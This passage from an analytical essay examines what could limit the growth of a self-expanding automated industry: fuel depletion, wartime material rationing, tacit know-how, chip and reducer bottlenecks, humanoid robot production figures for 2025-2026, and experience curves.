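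Depletion is a bigger problem because fuel, unlike the copper in a machine, is gone once it is used. Binder estimates that the world has used about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, of which about 500 billion went into building the equipment and structures that exist today. Another 1,500 billion barrels remain. Building a second economy of the same size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel used along the way, so there is enough oil for one doubling but probably not for two.

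Gas would last longer, because the world has used only about 16% of its recoverable gas. Binder expects serious gas shortages when the economy reaches eight to ten times its present size, after about three doublings. Coal could support many more doublings, but he thinks burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

Depletion would slow growth before oil and gas ran out. If it made their production five times as capital-intensive, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 per year. That is still higher than the 0.45 Binder calculates for solar power with four-hour batteries at 2030 prices. An industry designed only to grow as fast as possible might therefore keep using fossil fuels long after they became harder to extract, unless it had much better solar panels.

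### Shortages in the American war economy

The wartime industrial surge in the United States ran into material shortages. Munitions output almost doubled in one year, from just over $30 billion in 1942 to just under $60 billion in 1943 at nearly constant prices, according to figures quoted in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996).

Planners badly underestimated the materials the wartime surge would need. In 1939 a government board concluded that the country didn't need more capacity for making steel or aluminium. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* reports that military officials estimated an army of 4 million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, when the real figure was nearly 1 million tons.

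Factory space, machine tools and metals all became scarce in 1940 and 1941. The government responded by diverting materials from civilian use. In October 1941 it stopped non-essential construction and told manufacturers to stop using copper in almost all civilian products. Car production, which had been 4.7 million in 1937, fell to almost nothing in 1942.

By the summer of 1942, shipbuilders were short of steel plate, glass, valves, turbines and engines. Machine-tool makers increased their output more than sixfold during the war. By late 1944, the most serious shortage was of workers, including in the mines and steel mills. Except for materials the country had to import, such as rubber and tin, the problem was usually a lack of capacity or labour rather than of resources in the ground.

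The government first tried to share out materials by giving important contracts a high priority. Officials gave the top rating, A-1, to so many contracts that it became little more than permission to look for supplies. They added higher ratings, and the same thing happened to those.

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) replaced this system with rationing of steel, copper and aluminium. The army, the navy and other agencies told the Board how much metal they needed. The Board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed part of them on to suppliers along with their orders. Each allotment had a number, and the mills delivered metal only to buyers who had one.

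The Board didn't need to ration every part, because most weapons contained at least one of these metals. An agency that received only enough steel for half its planned tanks had to order fewer engines and gun sights too. By 1943 there were fourteen such agencies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to rescue war production, though many historians credit it with doing so. It took full effect only in July 1943, when munitions output had already grown enormously and the government was beginning to cut back. They think the earlier delays were mostly due to the time it takes to build factories and weapons. Their argument about the plan is persuasive, but it doesn't show that metals were never a limit, because the government had been restricting civilian use of them since 1941.

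Taking metal from civilians worked well because they used so much of it. Outbidding other buyers for copper would give an automated industry a similar head start, as would borrowing power from the grid.

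## Could know-how and hard-to-make parts hold everything else back?

Know-how means the designs for a product, the process recipes (such as which temperatures and times to use) and the skills that nobody has written down. An industry short of copper can get more by outbidding other buyers, but this doesn't work for a skill that nobody will sell or that nobody can put into words.

A manufacturing process can depend on something that even the experts don't know. The United States made a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads until about 1989, and needed more of it after 2000 to refurbish them. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old records, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The original workers hadn't known that it mattered, and the modern cleaning process removed it.

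### The last few percent of parts

An industry that makes 96% of its own mass still falls short of parts closure, and its imports double each time the industry does. The table shows what happens to a 100-tonne factory that imports 4% of the mass of everything it builds. That share is the low end of what designers of space factories expected.

| Doublings | Mass of the industry | Imports for the latest doubling | Total imports |
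| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| 5 | 3,200 tonnes | 64 tonnes | 124 tonnes |
| 10 | 102,400 tonnes | 2,048 tonnes | about 4,100 tonnes |
| 15 | 3.3 million tonnes | 66,000 tonnes | 131,000 tonnes |

Suppose the industry starts out doubling every year and its suppliers can send 256 tonnes of parts a year. That is just enough for the seventh doubling, which brings the industry to 12,800 tonnes. From then on, the industry can add only 256/0.04, or 6,400 tonnes a year, so the eighth doubling takes two years and the ninth takes four.

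If the suppliers' output grows, the industry's growth rate eventually falls to the growth rate of that output. For example, the output of today's advanced chip makers doubles about every five years, so an industry that had to buy all its advanced chips from them would eventually double only that often, however fast its own factories could work.

Halving the imported share allows one more doubling at full speed. Cutting it from 4% to 0.1% allows about five more doublings. The limit disappears only when the industry can make the last imported part itself or do without it.

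China's robot makers show how far a large industrial country has got towards parts closure. *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites a Shenzhen executive who says his company gets more than 90% of the key parts for its humanoid robots in China. Even if the figure is right, it covers only parts in the finished robot. Parts closure would also require making the machines that produce those parts, and the parts in those machines.

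### Advanced chips

The most advanced chips are probably the hardest product to make independently. Their makers need lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons.

ASML delivered its first prototype EUV machines to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use the technology in volume production until 2018 and 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

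Even with the machines it needs, a chip plant usually starts a new process with a low yield, the share of its chips that work. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, written by a Samsung engineer, says the most advanced plants have historically needed one to two years of production runs to improve their yield. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a plant processes a thousand wafers a day.

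A wafer takes about three months to finish, so one to two years allows only four to eight runs in sequence. AI could analyse each run much faster and test more variations at once, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. The engineer thinks a simulation accurate enough to avoid this wait is implausible.

Even experienced manufacturers can struggle to get a new process working. Intel, then one of the world's best chipmakers, planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process in 2016. In 2018 it said yields were still too low for volume production, and it didn't ship these chips in large numbers until 2019.

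The blogger dnhkng argues in *The Silicon Leash* that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human chip supply chain for at least 10 to 20 years, because of lithography and unwritten skills. The history of EUV lithography makes this plausible for an industry that has to develop everything from scratch. But an automated industry that grew out of today's economy could start with ASML's drawings and working machines, and perhaps the help of its staff.

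An automated industry could also use older chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making 7-nanometre-class chips by 2022 without EUV machines, though at a higher cost. Robots would need more chips if each were slower, which would slow growth somewhat but not stop it.

### Bearings, magnets and machine tools

The world makes tens of billions of ordinary bearings a year. But even a precision part that looks simple can be hard to make for a country that has never made it. China made most of the world's ballpoint pens in the 2010s while importing nearly all the special steel for the tips, which have to hold a tiny ball tightly while letting it roll. A state-owned steelmaker produced suitable steel in 2016, after about five years of work.

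Recovery is much faster when the know-how already exists. In August 1943, American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings. By September, production there had fallen to 35% of its earlier level. The Germans moved machines to other towns, drew on stocks and redesigned equipment to use fewer or simpler bearings. Output had largely recovered by autumn 1944, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

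Rare-earth magnets fall between these two cases. American companies helped invent the strongest type in the 1980s, but the United States had almost stopped making them by the mid-2000s, and China now makes about 90% of the world's supply. The American company MP Materials broke ground on a magnet factory in Texas in April 2022 and began trial production in January 2025, nearly three years later. Full commercial production takes longer because customers have to test the magnets first.

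Machine tools pose a different problem, because they make the parts for other machine tools and can pass on their errors. If each generation were copied from the last with errors 10% larger, the errors would be 2.6 times as large after ten generations. Toolmakers avoid this by measuring against independent references. For example, they can make flat plates without a flat original by grinding three plates against each other in pairs. Two plates might fit together because one is hollow and the other bulges, but all three can fit each other only if they are flat.

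Copying machines therefore doesn't have to make them less accurate, but keeping them accurate takes skill. Workers still scrape the sliding surfaces of some of the best machine tools by hand, removing a few thousandths of a millimetre at a time. An automated industry would have to teach robots to do this or design machines that don't need it.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are a useful test of whether know-how limits growth because companies are trying to scale up their production now. They are also one of the products a self-expanding industry might need most.

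For each part, Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world could make each year if robot makers got all of the present supply. The last column of the table compares this number with their estimate of about 16,000 humanoids made in 2025.

| Part | Humanoids a year it could supply | Doublings from 2025 output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 6 |
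| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million | 6.3 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 6.6 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 8.2 |

The first parts to run out are reducers, which are precise sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly and with more force. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many, which would lower the 500,000 to about 170,000.

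Reducers are still much easier to make than chips, because they need accuracy in micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. To reach that range from 16,000 in 2025, humanoid production would have to double every six to seven months for five years.

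They expect slower growth for established types of robot. Based on past surges such as wartime tank production, they estimate that output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots could double every 10 to 16 months. Output of robotic arms now takes about eight years to double. All these estimates assume that people run the factories, so they are a better guide to the first few years of an automated industry than to its later growth.

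In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd is more optimistic, estimating that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. The 90 million new cars made each year weigh about 135 billion kilograms in total, and a robot weighs 80 kilograms, so even half of that capacity by weight would produce about 840 million robots a year. Without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year, but he thinks advanced AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past expansions.

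Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. Building a billion robots a year, each with six planetary reducers, would take 6 billion reducers a year. The world now makes about 3 million, so production would have to double 11 times, or about every five and a half months for five years. A reader of Todd's article objected that robots are harder to assemble than cars because their many joints need precise parts and individual calibration, and guessed that the expansion would take 20 years. The objection about precision is sound, though little evidence supports the 20-year guess.

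### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* supports Denain and Rivière's figure for that year. Fortune (2026) reports a lower count of just over 13,000 from another research firm, Omdia.

Production of humanoid robots grew quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's data. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which would mean that output doubled in about seven months.

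At that pace, humanoids would need all of today's reducer supply sometime in 2028. But more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Only 13% went to manufacturing, where most are in trials.

The largest maker, the Chinese company AgiBot, grew unevenly. Koetsier, in *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months*, reports that it took two years to ship its first 1,000 robots and another year to reach 5,000, then shipped 5,000 more in 90 days. It seems to have stayed at about that rate, shipping 9,700 in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and about 4,600 in the third quarter, based on its 28.8% share of third-quarter shipments.

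Weak demand could explain this as well as production problems. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* argues that parts makers don't build dedicated production lines because robot makers order too little, which partly keeps robots expensive. If so, sudden demand for millions of robots would remove one of the main obstacles to making them.

Tesla has had more trouble. It planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, but Fortune reports that it shipped at most a few hundred in 2025.

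In 2026 Tesla converted part of its car factory in Fremont, California, to make Optimus robots. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the last cars left those lines in early May and that Tesla announced its first production-quality robots in October, without saying how many it had made. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That is about a million a year, twice as many robots of a typical design as the world's present supply of reducers could support.

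Replacing the car lines took about five months, but Tesla expects to need at least another year to reach full production. Clubic's *Elon Musk admet qu'Optimus est le produit le plus dur à fabriquer* (2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts with no existing supply chain, and that Musk expects the least mastered part to limit the pace of production.

Needing so many new parts is a problem because they must all arrive on time. If each of 10,000 parts has a one in 10,000 chance of being late, the chance that they all arrive on time is 37%. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being late, the chance that they all arrive on time falls to about one in 22,000. Chinese makers have an advantage because they can buy many of their parts from suppliers that already serve the electronics industry.

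The remaining problems at Tesla include the hands and a limited supply of rare-earth magnets from China, according to the Russian news report *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Binder doubts that robots need humanlike hands to do industrial work. People with simple two-hook prostheses have farmed and welded, and a factory designed for robots could attach tools directly to the robots' arms. Doing without humanlike hands would help with assembly lines, but it wouldn't make the gears or magnets easier to produce.

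### Can an industry copy its know-how?

Training a human machinist takes years, so a country with too few machinists has to wait for more. If an AI system learns to grind a precision bearing, a million robots could have the same skill the next day. The industry would have to learn each skill only once, so a lack of know-how would only delay the start.

The objection is that much know-how is specific to one site. A plant's water, vibration, suppliers and machines all differ slightly from those of the plant it copies. The Fogbank case shows that the crucial difference may be one nobody thought to measure. An AI-run plant could record far more than people do, but only what its sensors detect. The Samsung engineer says chip plants' sensors often miss the signals that would explain a defect.

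Chipmakers have learned to reduce this problem. In the 1980s, new Intel plants often took a long time to match the yield of the plant that had developed the process, partly because their engineers made changes to it. Intel then adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new plant duplicates everything that might affect the product, down to the layout of the pipes. Later plants generally matched the original plant's yield much sooner.

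TSMC had a similar result in Arizona. In October 2024, as its first plant there was about to start volume production, the head of its American business said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC had trained hundreds of American engineers in Taiwan and sent experienced staff to Arizona. A company that already has a working process can evidently repeat it on another continent without a long period of low yields.

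If new plants still need time to reach normal yield, the industry has to build them before it needs them, as it would with slow mines. The next table shows by what factor this raises the number of plants it must build, assuming they produce nothing useful until they reach normal yield.

| Doubling time of the industry | Three months of learning per site | One year of learning per site |
| --- | --- | --- |
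| 1 year | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 4,096 |

An industry that doubles every year could build twice as many chip plants, because they are a small part of its equipment, but one that doubles every month could not build 4,096 times as many. It would need plants that work properly within weeks, or a stock of chips large enough to last through many doublings.

Redesigned machines also need physical trials, which limit how quickly growth can speed up. An industry can keep growing by building the old design while it tests the new one, but the limit matters if it needs better technology to double in weeks. Some trials could be shorter than today's, because a robot that has to last only one year needs less testing for wear than one that has to last ten.

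The evidence on copying therefore supports treating know-how as a start-up delay for an industry that doubles about once a year with proven designs, but much less so for one that doubles every few weeks with machines nobody has built before.

### Learning by making more

Production usually gets cheaper with practice. An experience curve shows how much a product's cost falls each time the total amount ever made doubles. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use such curves to argue that an automated industry would speed up as it grew. If robots and other machines become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

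| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling, so they halve after about three doublings.

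Their argument implies a formula. Suppose the growth rate starts at g and doubles every n doublings of capacity. The time needed to grow by a factor of F is then

t = (n/g) × (1 − F^(−1/n))

For an industry that starts with a doubling time of one year, this gives the following results.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time to complete ten doublings | Doubling time by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
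| Costs never fall | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.4 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 3.9 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 9 hours |

The last row is absurd, since curing concrete and making wafers each take much longer than nine hours. Experience curves are based on units produced and leave out the time engineers need to learn from them. In the historical data, a doubling usually took years, so engineers had plenty of time for trials. If a doubling took five weeks, a one-year durability test would last about ten doublings.

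A commenter on *The industrial explosion* made the opposite objection, that a superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings than human engineers for the same improvement. This is plausible where the hard part is interpreting results, as in chip production, but less plausible where machines have to run until they fail.

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single type of equipment with a worse experience curve could hold growth back. Suppose an industry doubles in a year and 5% of the work of building a copy goes into parts that never get easier to make. Those parts account for 18 days of each doubling. If the work needed for everything else halves every three doublings, the doubling time falls to about two months after nine doublings and one month after 15, but it can never fall below 18 days.

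Hard-to-make parts would hardly matter at first, but would increasingly determine how fast the industry grows. Binder suspects that robots, vehicles and chips could hold growth back more than energy, but says they are harder to assess from first principles than a power supply. He could calculate a solar film's payback time from its materials, but there is no comparable way to calculate how many trials it takes to design a robot that works reliably for a year.
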